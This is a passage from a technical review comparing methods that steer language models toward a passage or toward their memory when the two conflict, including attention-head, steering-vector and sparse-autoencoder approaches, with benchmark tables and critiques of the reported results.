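The five tasks were NQ-Swap and the four parts of MemoTrap: proverb endings, proverb translations, endings for hateful statements, and questions on the history of science. The correct answer is the one the passage or instruction calls for. These are the average percentages.

| Model | Unsteered | Instruction | CAD | PH3 | JuNE | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
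| Gemma | 45.0 | 47.4 | 51.1 | 60.0 | 52.4 | 66.2 |
| Llama 2 | 34.9 | 39.5 | 41.4 | 51.9 | 48.6 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3 | 43.4 | 46.9 | 51.2 | 55.6 | 53.4 | 66.8 |
| OLMo | 38.2 | 35.5 | 41.4 | 50.8 | 54.6 | 56.5 |
| Phi-2 | 48.3 | 46.2 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 51.3 | 52.2 |
| StableLM | 40.2 | 41.1 | 45.9 | 48.4 | 41.6 | 49.9 |

JuICE has the highest average for all six models, but its lead over CAD on Phi-2 is only 0.3 points. MemoTrap, whose items are short and artificial, makes up four-fifths of each average. The proverb-ending task alone accounts for between a third and nearly half of JuICE's average gain on Gemma and the two Llamas, and it was also the task used to choose JuICE's heads.

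NQ-Swap is closer to what a search-based assistant does, because the model has to find an altered answer in a passage. The comparison with CAD looks quite different on NQ-Swap.

| NQ-Swap | Unsteered | CAD | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 38.7 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| Llama 2 | 24.5 | 29.8 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3 | 18.5 | 34.7 | 35.3 |
| OLMo | 17.1 | 41.0 | 27.4 |
| Phi-2 | 24.8 | 41.1 | 30.1 |
| StableLM | 10.4 | 37.0 | 13.0 |

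CAD clearly beat JuICE on three of the six models, while JuICE won by a wide margin only on Llama 2. CAD did this with α fixed at 1, whereas Li and colleagues tuned JuICE's strengths. The heads found with proverbs may not be the ones that matter most for reading passages. Selecting heads with examples from NQ-Swap might have worked better, but the paper doesn't test this.

Two of the baselines may also be unreliable. OLMo's CAD scores on all four parts of MemoTrap are identical to its scores with the instruction, which suggests a copying error in the results. Unsteered Llama 3 scored 18.5% on NQ-Swap, whereas the same-sized model scored 47.8% in Khandelwal and colleagues' tests of CoCoA. The prompts or scoring must have differed considerably, so part of JuICE's improvement may come from correcting a format that suited the model badly.

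### Tuning and changes in wording

Four examples are enough to choose the heads, but the method also requires values for β⁺ and β⁻. Li and colleagues used validation data to choose β⁺ from the whole numbers 0 to 5 and β⁻ from 0 to −3. At β⁺ = 5, a head's output is multiplied by six if it is the same in both runs.

The paper doesn't specify the size of the validation set or whether one pair of strengths served all the tasks. The results suggest that the strengths were tuned separately for each task. With JuNE, Gemma's score on NQ-Swap is exactly the unsteered 38.7%, as it would be if both strengths were zero, but its score on hateful endings improved from 70.7% to 79.3%. If so, an operator would need labelled examples for each new use, including some that show which source to trust.

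The published version adds checks on these settings. Li and colleagues varied the number of selection examples from 1 to 10, the number of heads from 1 to 30 and the magnitude of both strengths from 0 to 5, changing one setting at a time. Accuracy was high over wide ranges, and even a single example could identify useful heads. But all these checks used Gemma and capital cities, the topic used to select the heads, so they give little evidence of how sensitive JuICE is to these settings on topics where its heads have to transfer, such as company founders.

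Rewording the prompts made steering somewhat weaker. One rewording starts both the false statement and the unfinished sentence with "It's crucial to know that". Others replace the false paragraph with another on the same theme. JuICE's averages under the two kinds of conflict were as follows.

| Model | Substitution: original → reworded | Coherent: original → reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 75.3 → 64.5 | 73.4 → 70.5 |
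| Llama 2 | 82.5 → 75.7 | 83.0 → 76.7 |
| Llama 3 | 84.2 → 70.8 | 84.7 → 70.7 |

The unsteered models scored below 4% on all of these reworded conflicts, so JuICE still had a very large effect. Some individual results fell much further than the averages. For example, Llama 3's accuracy on athletes' sports under coherent conflict dropped from 95.9% to 63.3%, although the fact and the false claim hadn't changed.

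All of these prompts also state the false answer outright, in a paragraph of a few sentences at most. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) use "irrelevant context" on the project page for *Taming Knowledge Conflict in Language Models* to mean a context that misleads a model whose memory is correct. ParaConflict doesn't measure robustness to passages unrelated to the question, and it doesn't include passages that are partly useful and partly wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts are often only partly irrelevant, and that on more abstract subjects the context and memory may not offer two distinct answers.

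### Computing cost

JuICE runs the model twice on the whole prompt, including the passage, which CAD's second run omits. In the earlier example, with a 1,000-token passage and a short question and answer, CAD added about 4% to the arithmetic. JuICE would double the arithmetic if it repeats both runs for each token of the answer. For a short prompt and a long reply, the two methods need about the same amount of arithmetic.

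Li and colleagues write that storing the first run's outputs may slightly slow the model and use more memory, and that JuICE may not suit applications where efficiency comes first. "Slightly" seems to understate the overhead of the whole method, since most of it comes from the second run rather than the storage. They report no timings.

The two runs are identical until they reach the earliest selected head, so an efficient implementation could compute the layers before that head only once. It could then move both runs through the remaining layers together as a batch, passing each saved output straight from one run to the other. Batching would shorten the delay but not remove the extra arithmetic.

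The tests also covered only six small base models. None had been trained as an assistant, and the largest had 8 billion parameters, which is partly why instructions were a weak baseline. Larger models have more heads and layers, so the second run may have more interactions to correct, but the unwanted answer may also have more routes to the output.

### Conflicts within memory

A model's memory can also contain conflicting answers, because its training texts contradict each other. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) uses JuICE to study these conflicts. The model is given a question without a passage, so both competing answers come from its memory.

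To create controlled conflicts, they invented 2,000 people and wrote a short biography of each. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography that changed the person's university or employer. For example, one biography says Niels Cavalli studied at the University of Ukopnwm, and the other says he studied at the University of Ohfgrgr. They then trained four models further on these biographies. To test real topics, they did the same with 2,000 contexts from DynamicQA, half of which had conflicting versions.

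Pham and colleagues took questions to which a model gave the second, altered answer and tried to change that answer to the first. For each question, they found the 30 heads that contributed most directly to the first answer, using the same kind of calculation as head attribution. JuICE then added the saved outputs of these heads, multiplied by 5. For comparison, the researchers switched off the 30 heads that contributed most to the second answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed as intended.

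| Model | Invented people: heads off | Invented people: JuICE | Real subjects: heads off | Real subjects: JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 64.6 | 96.0 | 43.4 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 91.5 | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| OPT-2.7B | 47.6 | 99.4 | 51.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5 | 83.9 | 33.1 | 48.3 |

JuICE was very effective on invented people and noticeably less effective on real subjects. On real subjects, it also beat a third method, which replaced the outputs of the heads behind the second answer with outputs from a copy of the model that had never been exposed to the contradictions. On invented people, a similar method did better than JuICE for Llama and Qwen, using replacement outputs from a question about another person with the desired university or employer.

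This version of JuICE is more a research tool than a way to steer a model in use, because the experimenter has to know the desired answer in advance to find the heads that promote it, and chooses a new set of heads for each question. Li and colleagues' version uses one set for all questions. The selected heads already add directly to the desired answer's logit, so strengthening them fivefold should raise that answer's probability. The failures are more informative than the successes, especially with Qwen, where more than half of the answers about real subjects didn't change as intended.

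The comparison with switching heads off doesn't isolate the benefit of two runs either, because the two-run method strengthens one group of heads while the other method switches off a different group. The relevant control would have been a one-run version that strengthened the same heads fivefold, but Pham and colleagues don't report one.

Some of the failures seem to come from heads that support both answers. When Pham and colleagues excluded heads that ranked highly for both, JuICE's success on real subjects rose from 57.3% to 73.2% for Llama, from 68.4% to 87.1% for OPT, and from 48.3% to 55.5% for Qwen. GPT-2 XL stayed at 77.7%. Only about 5 to 11 heads per question remained, so choosing heads that favoured one answer mattered more than strengthening as many as possible. Heads that favoured one answer were more common for the invented people, which may explain part of the gap between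 the two tests.

Pham and colleagues also looked for a fixed group of heads that settles conflicts within memory in general. They took the 5 to 27 heads that ranked highly in at least half of the questions and replaced their outputs with those from the conflict-free copy. On real subjects, this changed 2.8% to 29.3% of answers as intended, depending on the model. They conclude that separate groups of heads probably retrieve the competing facts, and that the stronger signal determines the answer. Li and colleagues' fixed set may transfer better because a conflict with the context is always between copying from the prompt and recalling from training. When both facts are memorised, such as two universities, there is no such consistent difference for a small set of heads to use.

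## Steering along directions and features inside the model

PH3 and JuICE both depend on a list of attention heads, and a head's role can change with the prompt. But every head writes its output to the residual stream, so an operator can leave the heads alone and edit the stream itself. The simplest edit adds a fixed vector at one layer:

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one token position and $v$ is the vector. Whether a positive α favours the context or memory depends on how $v$ is defined.

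If $v$ is added at a middle layer, the remaining layers can turn a general shift towards memory into the right answer for each question, such as Paris for the capital of France and Canberra for the capital of Australia. Adding $v$ after the last layer would change the logits in much the same way for every question, so a vector that promoted Paris for France would also promote it for Australia.

Researchers usually find $v$ by comparing the model's activations on two sets of prompts. The vector's effect depends on how the two sets differ.

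### A switch found with the help of a fine-tuned copy

Minder and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ only in an instruction. In one pair, both prompts claim that Paris is in England and ask where Paris is, but one tells the model to ignore the context and the other tells it to listen only to the context. The right answers are France and England, respectively. Their measure, pair accuracy, counts a question as correct only if the model gets both versions right, so a model that always follows the context scores zero.

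They found the direction in four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples, so that it reliably obeys both instructions.
2. Run the copy on both versions of a prompt. Replace the attention outputs at the last token of one run with those of the other, and find the layers where this reverses the choice. In Llama these were layers 12 to 16.
3. At layer 16, learn a direction $u$ of length 1. Training adjusts $u$ until exchanging only the part of the residual stream that lies along it makes the model follow the other instruction.
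4. Remove the instruction from the prompt and set that part to a fixed value $c$:

$$h'=h-(u\cdot h)\,u+c\,u$$

Setting $c$ to 6 favours the context, and setting it to −6 favours memory. Unlike adding a vector, setting $c$ gives every prompt the same value along $u$. For example, if two prompts start with values of 5 and −2 along $u$, setting $c$ to −6 brings both to −6, whereas adding −6 would bring them to −1 and −8.

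The fine-tuned copy reached a pair accuracy of 95% with written instructions and 83% with the switch alone. The same direction gave 73% on the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had never trained on the task, well above that model's accuracy with written instructions. It also worked on the base model when the prompt included ten worked examples. Without examples the base model scored 0%, probably because it had not been trained to answer questions on request. The direction was relatively ineffective on a fine-tuned copy of the base model. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B.

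Fine-tuning therefore helped find the direction but didn't create it. An operator still has to fine-tune a copy of a new model before using this method on it.

The switch seems to act before the model retrieves the answer from the passage. When Minder and colleagues traced the two answers through the layers, the memory answer depended mainly on layers 13 to 18, while most of the context answer arrived after layer 24. Both answers also depended on layer 24, so the researchers suggest that this layer loads one answer or the other according to the setting made earlier.

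The control worked better when the models could copy the answer from the passage. In one test, the question was an arithmetic expression and the passage redefined part of it. The models did better when the passage gave the final result, such as (5+1)/2 = 7, than when it changed only a step, such as 5+1 = 8.

### ContextFocus: contrasting a passage and an instruction with neither

In *ContextFocus*, Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) built a steering vector without a fine-tuned copy of the model. For each of 1,501 questions from NQ-Swap, they ran the model once on the question alone and once with a passage and an instruction to use it. They subtracted the first activation from the second at the last token and averaged the differences to get the vector. They used 20 wordings of the instruction so that the vector would not capture one particular phrasing. Adding the vector with a positive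 multiplier makes the model favour the context, and they tested only this direction.

They tried steering at each layer in turn on 200 held-out questions and chose the best one, which was layer 13 for Llama-3.1-8B and layer 32 for Llama-3.1-70B. They then added the vector, multiplied by 2, at every token of the answer.

The main test was ConFiQA, a set of questions whose passages contain false facts. The table gives the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that followed the passage. The special prompt attributes the passage to a man named Bob and asks for the answer in Bob's opinion.

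| Questions | Unsteered | Special prompt | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 35.3 | 70.4 | 70.9 | 77.5 |
| Several steps, one false fact | 30.2 | 36.9 | 54.5 | 48.9 |
| Several steps, several false facts | 12.5 | 30.0 | 53.3 | 48.6 |

Changing the prompt worked as well as steering on simple questions, but steering was much better on questions with several steps. On these harder questions, this model did worse with both methods together than with steering alone, although Anand and colleagues write that the two complement each other. Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B did best with both.

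The vector removes some useful content. In one example, the passage calls the basketball player Kyle Korver a center. The unsteered model replies that Korver is a shooting guard, while the steered model repeats the passage's claim. The average answer shrank from 31 tokens to 16, probably in part because such corrections disappeared.

Vector addition barely slows the model down. Mistral took 1.16 seconds per answer without steering, 1.18 with it, and 4.25 with COIECD. But only a narrow range of steering strengths is useful. On 1,000 ConFiQA questions, Llama-3.1-8B followed the passage 60.3% of the time at a multiplier of 1, 70.8% at 2, 57.3% at 3 and 24.3% at 4. At 4, more than half of the outputs were visibly repetitive.

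Anand and colleagues built separate vectors from the passage and the instruction to see which part of the contrast mattered. On NQ-Swap, the passage vector raised the share of answers that followed the context from 55.5% to 67.0%, the instruction vector raised it to 64.0%, and the combined vector raised it to 75.4%. So a vector labelled "context faithfulness" mixes at least two things, the presence of a passage and the instruction to follow it.

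### A direction from average activations

Lou and colleagues used no instruction. They compared questions with and without a conflicting passage, and their method steers both ways:

1. Keep questions that the model answers correctly from memory, including in four paraphrases, but gets wrong when it sees the false passage.
2. Run the model on each question alone ("clean") and with the passage ("conflict"). Record the residual stream at the final token, and average each set at every layer.
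3. For each layer $i$, compute the cosine similarity of the two averages:

$$s_i=\frac{\bar h^{\,i}_{\text{clean}}\cdot \bar h^{\,i}_{\text{conflict}}}{\|\bar h^{\,i}_{\text{clean}}\|\;\|\bar h^{\,i}_{\text{conflict}}\|}$$

4. Choose the layer $\ell$ with the lowest similarity, which is where the averages differ most in angle. Leave out the final layer, which mostly reflects the word the model is about to write.
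5. Subtract one average from the other at that layer:

$$v=\bar h^{\,\ell}_{\text{clean}}-\bar h^{\,\ell}_{\text{conflict}}$$

6. When the model reads a new prompt, replace the residual stream $h$ at layer $\ell$ and the final token with $h+\alpha v$.

A positive α favours memory, because $v$ points from the state with a passage to the state without one. The selected layer was 10 for Llama-3.1-8B, 16 for Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and 21 for Qwen3-8B.

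As an invented example, suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions. The clean average is (3, 1) and the conflict average is (1, 3), so their cosine is 0.6 and $v$ is (2, −2). A prompt with the false sentence about Lyon gives the state (1.5, 2.5). Steering with α = 1 moves this state to (3.5, 0.5), close to the clean average, while α = −1 moves it to (−0.5, 4.5), further from the clean average than where it started.

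In this formula, α = 1 cancels the average effect of a passage at that position, and a higher α overshoots. A negative α exaggerates the effect, much as CAD does with logits. But CAD measures the effect of the current passage, which takes a second run, whereas Lou and colleagues measure an average effect once and reuse it.

On NQ-Swap, steering raised the share of memory answers by 8 to 48 percentage points across the four models, and the share of context answers by 6 to 19. Steering still changed the answers when the evidence in the context was stronger. At the highest of four evidence levels, Llama gave the memory answer 17.1% of the time without steering and 47.9% with it.

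Between the two extremes, some answers combine both sources. Asked who overthrew the Mongols and founded the Ming dynasty, Gemma first gave the passage's false name, then "Cliff Williams (Zhu Yuanzhang)", and finally Zhu Yuanzhang alone. These mixtures may occur because the edit changes only one token position, so later tokens can still attend to the false name in the passage. Some answers never changed. When a passage placed Antarctica's George V Coast in Africa, the model answered Africa even at α = 3.

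The best place for the edit also varies by model. Lou and colleagues say that editing after a layer's MLP gives stronger control than editing before it, but their results show this clearly only for Gemma. For Llama, Qwen and Mistral, editing before the MLP was better in at least one of the two directions.

### What the aligned and irrelevant passages show

A vector built from prompts with and without a conflicting passage might encode only the presence of a passage rather than the conflict. To check this, Lou and colleagues built two more vectors in the same way, one using passages that supported the right answer and one using passages from unrelated questions. The table gives the percentage of memory answers when steering towards memory, then the percentage of context answers when steering towards context.

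| Dataset | Unsteered | Conflicting passages | Aligned passages | Irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.9 / 81.7 | 86.5 / 96.5 | 72.6 / 84.4 | 74.0 / 83.2 |
| MacNoise | 46.2 / 27.4 | 73.5 / 44.5 | 67.1 / 31.2 | 62.1 / 34.0 |
| MemoTrap | 67.1 / 29.7 | 84.1 / 57.0 | 71.7 / 49.9 | 75.3 / 47.5 |
| CounterFact | 36.0 / 60.8 | 54.4 / 64.1 | 46.1 / 57.6 | 49.1 / 55.1 |

The vector from conflicting passages worked best everywhere, so conflict adds something. But when steering towards memory, the vector from irrelevant passages achieved 48% to 82% of the conflict vector's gain, depending on the dataset. The three vectors also had cosines of 0.87 to 0.90 with each other, so the angles between them were less than 30 degrees in a space with thousands of dimensions. Much of the direction therefore seems to encode whether the model has a passage. Conflict made more difference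 when steering towards context, except on MemoTrap.

A cleaner comparison would subtract prompts with conflicting passages from prompts with aligned ones, since both contain a passage. Lou and colleagues list this vector among their controls but report no steering results for it.

### How far the direction transfers

A vector derived from short substitution conflicts also steered the model on coherent conflicts about the same facts. In CounterFact, vectors learned from one kind of fact, such as religion or sport, also affected answers about five other kinds. This transfer is an advantage over choosing heads by testing them on short statements, because Li and colleagues found that some heads had the opposite effect in longer passages.

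Lou and colleagues then applied the vector and strengths chosen on NQ-Swap, unchanged, to four other datasets. The table gives the share of answers from the desired source.

| Test data | Llama, memory | Llama, context | Gemma, memory | Gemma, context | Qwen, memory | Qwen, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacNoise | 46.2 → 60.0 | 27.0 → 34.1 | 45.5 → 77.6 | 25.6 → 43.0 | 50.4 → 56.4 | 22.6 → 33.7 |
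| ParaConflict | 15.8 → 83.9 | 81.4 → 90.8 | 27.6 → 92.8 | 70.4 → 92.8 | 2.4 → 27.4 | 95.8 → 96.5 |
| CounterFact | 35.7 → 38.9 | 60.0 → 60.7 | 48.0 → 76.8 | 48.1 → 73.3 | 26.3 → 39.8 | 67.1 → 72.7 |
| MemoTrap | 66.7 → 75.4 | 30.0 → 53.3 | 76.1 → 78.8 | 16.2 → 20.2 | 83.8 → 85.8 | 5.3 → 13.4 |

Every figure rose, but the gains ranged from less than one point to 68 points. On CounterFact, steering had a strong effect on Gemma but hardly any on Llama. The reverse was true on MemoTrap when steering towards context. An operator can expect the direction to transfer, but can't predict how large the effect will be.

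In a separate check on Llama, Lou and colleagues varied α on the same datasets and reported how many outputs were valid. When they steered towards memory at the selected strengths, the number fell from 1,047 to 749 on MacNoise and from 2,160 to 1,565 on CounterFact. The percentages in that check cover only the valid outputs, so they don't reflect this loss of more than a quarter of the answers.

### Context-aware neurons and sparse features

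A vector built from averages can also capture other differences between the two sets of prompts, such as their length. Other methods are meant to edit smaller parts of the model that are more specific to the conflict between context and memory.

IRCAN strengthens selected neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. It chooses them by comparing each neuron's activation with and without the passage and estimating how much the change contributes to the passage's answer. IRCAN had very little effect in Wang and colleagues' two-option tests. In Lou and colleagues' free-text tests, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of memory answers on NQ-Swap from 33.7% to 49.5%, presumably by weakening the neurons instead of strengthening them.

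One problem with neurons is that many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that tries to untangle them. It rewrites the residual stream as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary of directions:

$$z=\sigma\big(W(h-b)+b'\big)\qquad h\approx b+\sum_i z_i f_i$$

Each direction $f_i$ is a feature, and its activation $z_i$ is how strongly it is present. The function σ prevents negative activations. Training adjusts the directions $f_i$, the matrix $W$ and the offsets $b$ and $b'$ so that the sum stays close to $h$ while nearly all the activations are zero. The dictionary can have 131,000 features for one layer. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, so that editing it changes nothing else.

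SpARE, by Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, uses such features to steer in either direction. All of its example prompts contain a conflicting passage, and it divides them by the source the model chose. Simply having a passage therefore can't distinguish the two groups. The method works as follows:

1. Measure how much each feature's activation reveals about whether the model will answer from the context or memory. The measure is mutual information, the average of the pointwise version from which Shi and colleagues derived CAD.
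2. Keep the most informative features, and label each a context feature or a memory feature according to the group in which it is more active on average.
3. For a new prompt, remove the features of the unwanted source and add those of the desired one.

To steer towards memory, the amounts to remove and add are

$$z_i^-=\min(z_i,\,z_i^C)\qquad z_i^+=\max(z_i^M-z_i,\,0)$$

and the edit is

$$h'=h+\alpha\sum_i\,(z_i^+-z_i^-)\,f_i$$

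Here $z_i^C$ is the usual activation of a context feature when the model follows the context, and $z_i^M$ is the usual activation of a memory feature when it follows memory. Each is zero for all other features. Suppose SpARE is steering towards memory. If a context feature usually has an activation of 4 but now has 2.5, SpARE removes 2.5. If a memory feature usually has an activation of 3 but now has 1, SpARE adds 2. To steer towards context, $z_i^C$ and $z_i^M$ swap places, so α is positive in both directions.

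The table gives the percentage of exact matches with the desired source's answer, without and with SpARE.

| Model | NQ-Swap, memory | NQ-Swap, context | MacNoise, memory | MacNoise, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26.6 → 47.5 | 42.7 → 77.7 | 19.0 → 30.7 | 69.4 → 92.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22.2 → 43.8 | 41.7 → 69.3 | 22.4 → 35.4 | 62.4 → 87.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26.3 → 44.1 | 46.0 → 73.8 | 17.1 → 35.5 | 59.3 → 88.0 |

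On NQ-Swap with Llama-3-8B, putting worked examples of the desired behaviour in the prompt came within about four points of SpARE in both directions.

Both parts of the edit were necessary. When Zhao and colleagues only removed the unwanted features, accuracy fell to zero, and when they only added the desired ones, accuracy was lower than without steering. Reducing the passage's influence is therefore not enough to make the model answer from memory.

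SpARE adds and subtracts features while leaving the rest of the original residual stream vector in place. Replacing the whole vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction reduced accuracy to almost nothing, because the reconstruction leaves out information the model needs. SpARE also requires an autoencoder trained for the model, and Zhao and colleagues had to train their own for Llama-2-7B.

### Fewer features or more?

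In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that SpARE edits many features that contribute little. On Gemma-2-9B, some single features steered better than all the selected features in their layer combined. In one layer, the most effective feature ranked fairly low by mutual information.

Their method looks for features that many others activate. It strengthens each candidate feature by itself and, in the candidate's layer and each later one, draws an arrow from the candidate to the five features whose activations rise most. The features that receive the most arrows become the key features. The method then finds the layer whose key feature changes the most answers by itself, and strengthens the key features in that layer and earlier ones. On Gemma, it strengthened only eight features.

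Zhang and colleagues steered only towards context, on questions where the model had ignored the passage. They report an average relative improvement of 18% over SpARE, or about 10 percentage points. More than half of that gain comes from Gemma on MacNoise, where SpARE's accuracy was 43.0% and theirs was 75.8%. They attribute SpARE's low score there to a poor choice of layers. The average gain over the other five comparisons was under 6 points.

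Steering with key features, the smaller edit, did less damage than SpARE to answers that were already right. On examples without a conflict, accuracy was 95.0% to 99.2% with key features and 76.8% to 95.3% with SpARE.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the usual statistical ranking picks the wrong features. But instead of using fewer features, it gets better results on other text-generation tasks by adding low-ranked features that resemble the chosen ones.

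### Is copying easier to induce than recall?

Zhao and colleagues found that every method they tested was weaker at steering towards memory than towards context. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) studied this imbalance in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, using three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They placed the same false name either in a sentence that answers the question or in an irrelevant one. For example, when the question is which continent Elkhorn Ridge is in, one sentence says that the ridge is in the Americas and the other mentions the Americas as a source of heirloom seeds.

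Their vector is the average activation for irrelevant sentences minus the average for relevant ones, so a positive α favours memory. They usually took the activations at the false name and added the vector there.

An edit with α = −3 was enough to make the models copy the false name. It worked whether applied at the false name, the subject of the question or the last token, and it barely affected fluency. Making the models recall the true answer took α = 30, and this edit worked only at the false name. It also sharply raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a text, which suggests the output was becoming less natural. In Gemma-2-2B, it reduced later attention to the false name and increased attention to the subject.

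The size of the gap is uncertain. Farahani and colleagues tried strengths of only 1, 3, 30 and 100, so recall may have needed much less than 30. Their prompt also told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there, which favours copying even before steering. Copying was easier to induce but less successful in Gemma on PopQA, where it peaked at 34%, compared with 66% for recall, though the two tests started from different kinds of passage.

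Lou and colleagues' results don't fit a general rule that memory is harder to restore. On NQ-Swap, their vector produced larger gains towards memory than towards context for three of the four models. They applied it at the end of the prompt, which Farahani and colleagues found was too late to restore recall. The two studies used different models, vectors and passages, so the imbalance may depend on how strongly a model already favours one source.

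### One direction or many parts?

According to Lou and colleagues, language models represent the choice between context and memory linearly, and a single direction can control it. Minder and colleagues suggest that one such subspace may be fundamental to many language models. Their strongest evidence is that a direction found in a fine-tuned model also works in the untuned versions. Across several versions of Llama, they also found a correlation of 0.91 between how well a version followed instructions to use context or memory and how widely those instructions separated its activations along the direction.

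But many parts of the model may contribute to the choice even when editing one direction controls it. Many heads and MLPs write to the residual stream before the edited layer, and a single edit can influence all those that read from it afterwards. Minder and colleagues found that several layers set the direction and that others fetch the answers. Zhang and colleagues found features resembling their main key feature across layers 26 to 29 of Gemma, and their edit worked better over several layers than with any one feature. Pham and colleagues failed to find a small set of heads that settles conflicts within memory, which also suggests a spread-out process, although that is a different kind of conflict.

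Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Simulated Adoption*, offer more indirect evidence. They gave three models exam questions with a wrong answer presented as fact, and kept the cases in which the model switched to it. They then compared the resulting shift in the residual stream with the direction that raises the logit of the correct answer. The average cosines were between −0.15 and −0.06, so the two were nearly at right angles. A cosine of −1 would mean that the false claim pushes directly against the correct answer. Zhang and Lin conclude that the claim bypasses the model's memory without erasing it.

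However, vectors in such large spaces are normally almost at right angles. Two random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. The measured cosines are further from zero, so the false claim does push slightly against the correct answer. The comparison also uses a different direction for each correct answer, so it can't show whether the shifts for different questions share one direction, as Lou and colleagues' method requires, or are spread over many.

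The steering studies differ on where in the model the direction is. The table lists the layers each study edited in 8-billion-parameter Llama models.

| Study | How the two sets of prompts differ | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | Conflicting passage absent or present | 10 |
| Anand and colleagues | Passage and instruction present or absent | 13 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Model followed the context or its memory | 13–16 |
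| Minder and colleagues | Instruction to follow or ignore the context | 16 |

The four studies may have found the same signal at different layers, or different signals that all affect the answer. Lou and colleagues ran the other three methods as baselines but don't report the angles between the resulting directions. One test would be to erase one study's direction from the residual stream and see whether the others still steer the model.

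## How the methods compare on common and harder tests

Most results so far come from each method's developers, who chose their own models, questions and rival methods. Three groups have since run many methods on the same questions. All three found that a method's success depends heavily on the kind of passage, but they disagree about how good some methods are.

### One benchmark, three kinds of passage

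*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven techniques on 11 models, from GPT-2 XL to GPT-4.1. Four are steering methods: COIECD, ACD and the two directions of PH3. The others are fine-tuning, a search for the best prompt, and a "multi-agent" procedure in which the model checks its own use of the passage. *CUB* did not test CSKS or JuICE.

Each question comes with a gold passage, which supports the right answer, a conflicting one, or an irrelevant one. The questions come from three datasets:

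- CounterFact has unfinished sentences, 80% of them about capitals. The "passage" is a single sentence with an average length of 46 characters.
- NQ is Natural Questions, with Wikipedia passages that average 1,810 characters. The conflicting version swaps in a false answer, as NQ-Swap does. The irrelevant passage is another paragraph from the same page, chosen because it looks relevant.
- DRUID has claims from fact-checking sites, with evidence from the web. The model answers True, False or None.

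The main score depends only on the first token of the answer, $\hat t$. Let $t_C$ be the token that the passage supports and $t_M$ the token the model would give without a passage. The score for one question is

$$s=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the passage is relevant and } \hat t=t_C\\ 1 & \text{if the passage is irrelevant and } \hat t=t_M\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the running example, the answer Lyon scores 1 after the false sentence about Lyon, and Paris scores 1 after a passage about French cheese. The average over gold and conflicting passages measures faithfulness, and the average over irrelevant ones measures robustness. Neither depends on whether the answer is true, so a model gets full marks for repeating a false passage, or for keeping a wrong answer when the passage is irrelevant.

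For most methods that needed tuning, Hagström and colleagues used 198 validation questions per dataset to choose the settings with the best average score over the three kinds of passage. For COIECD, those settings made the method ignore every passage, which guarantees a perfect robustness score, so the researchers tuned it on gold passages instead.

### Near-perfect scores on single sentences

The table shows how often models followed a conflicting passage. PH3 is used here to favour the context. It has no results for the GPT models because it needs access to the model's internals.

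| Model | CounterFact, unaided | Best prompt | PH3 | NQ, unaided | Best prompt | PH3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.1 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 41.1 | 57.5 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 65.6 | 66.5 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 25.9 | 98.6 | 84.0 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6 | 100.0 | – | 54.7 | 47.0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.7 | 95.6 | – | 54.2 | 49.2 | – |

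On CounterFact, the right prompt makes almost any model follow a false sentence. On NQ, the best prompt usually changes little, and it lowers the scores of both GPT models. In Hagström and colleagues' detailed results for CounterFact, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached only 42.5% with PH3, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct only 18.0% with fine-tuning. These results don't support their statement that both methods bring every model close to a perfect score.

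The large gains on CounterFact are partly due to a weak default prompt, which is just the sentence to complete. The default prompts for NQ and DRUID include instructions and two worked examples. Hagström and colleagues ask whether some methods only make up for a poor prompt. PH3 had another advantage on CounterFact because they had also used CounterFact items to find its heads.

The near-perfect scores would also be a bad outcome for most users. Without steering, GPT-4.1 mini gave the true answer to 95.3% of the CounterFact questions that came with a false sentence, but with the best-scoring prompt it gave the true answer to none of them.

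### Faithfulness against robustness

On NQ, most techniques changed the overall score by a few points at most. The table gives the average change in percentage points, calculated from the published scores. Each technique ran on 6 to 11 models, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Technique | Gold | Conflicting | Irrelevant | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −1.4 | +1.6 | +5.9 | +2.0 |
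| Best prompt | +1.2 | +0.3 | +2.3 | +1.3 |
| Multi-agent | −4.3 | −7.7 | +23.2 | +3.8 |
| COIECD | −0.3 | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| ACD | −2.9 | −5.2 | +16.6 | +2.9 |
| PH3, favouring context | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| PH3, favouring memory | −9.4 | −9.3 | +0.1 | −6.2 |

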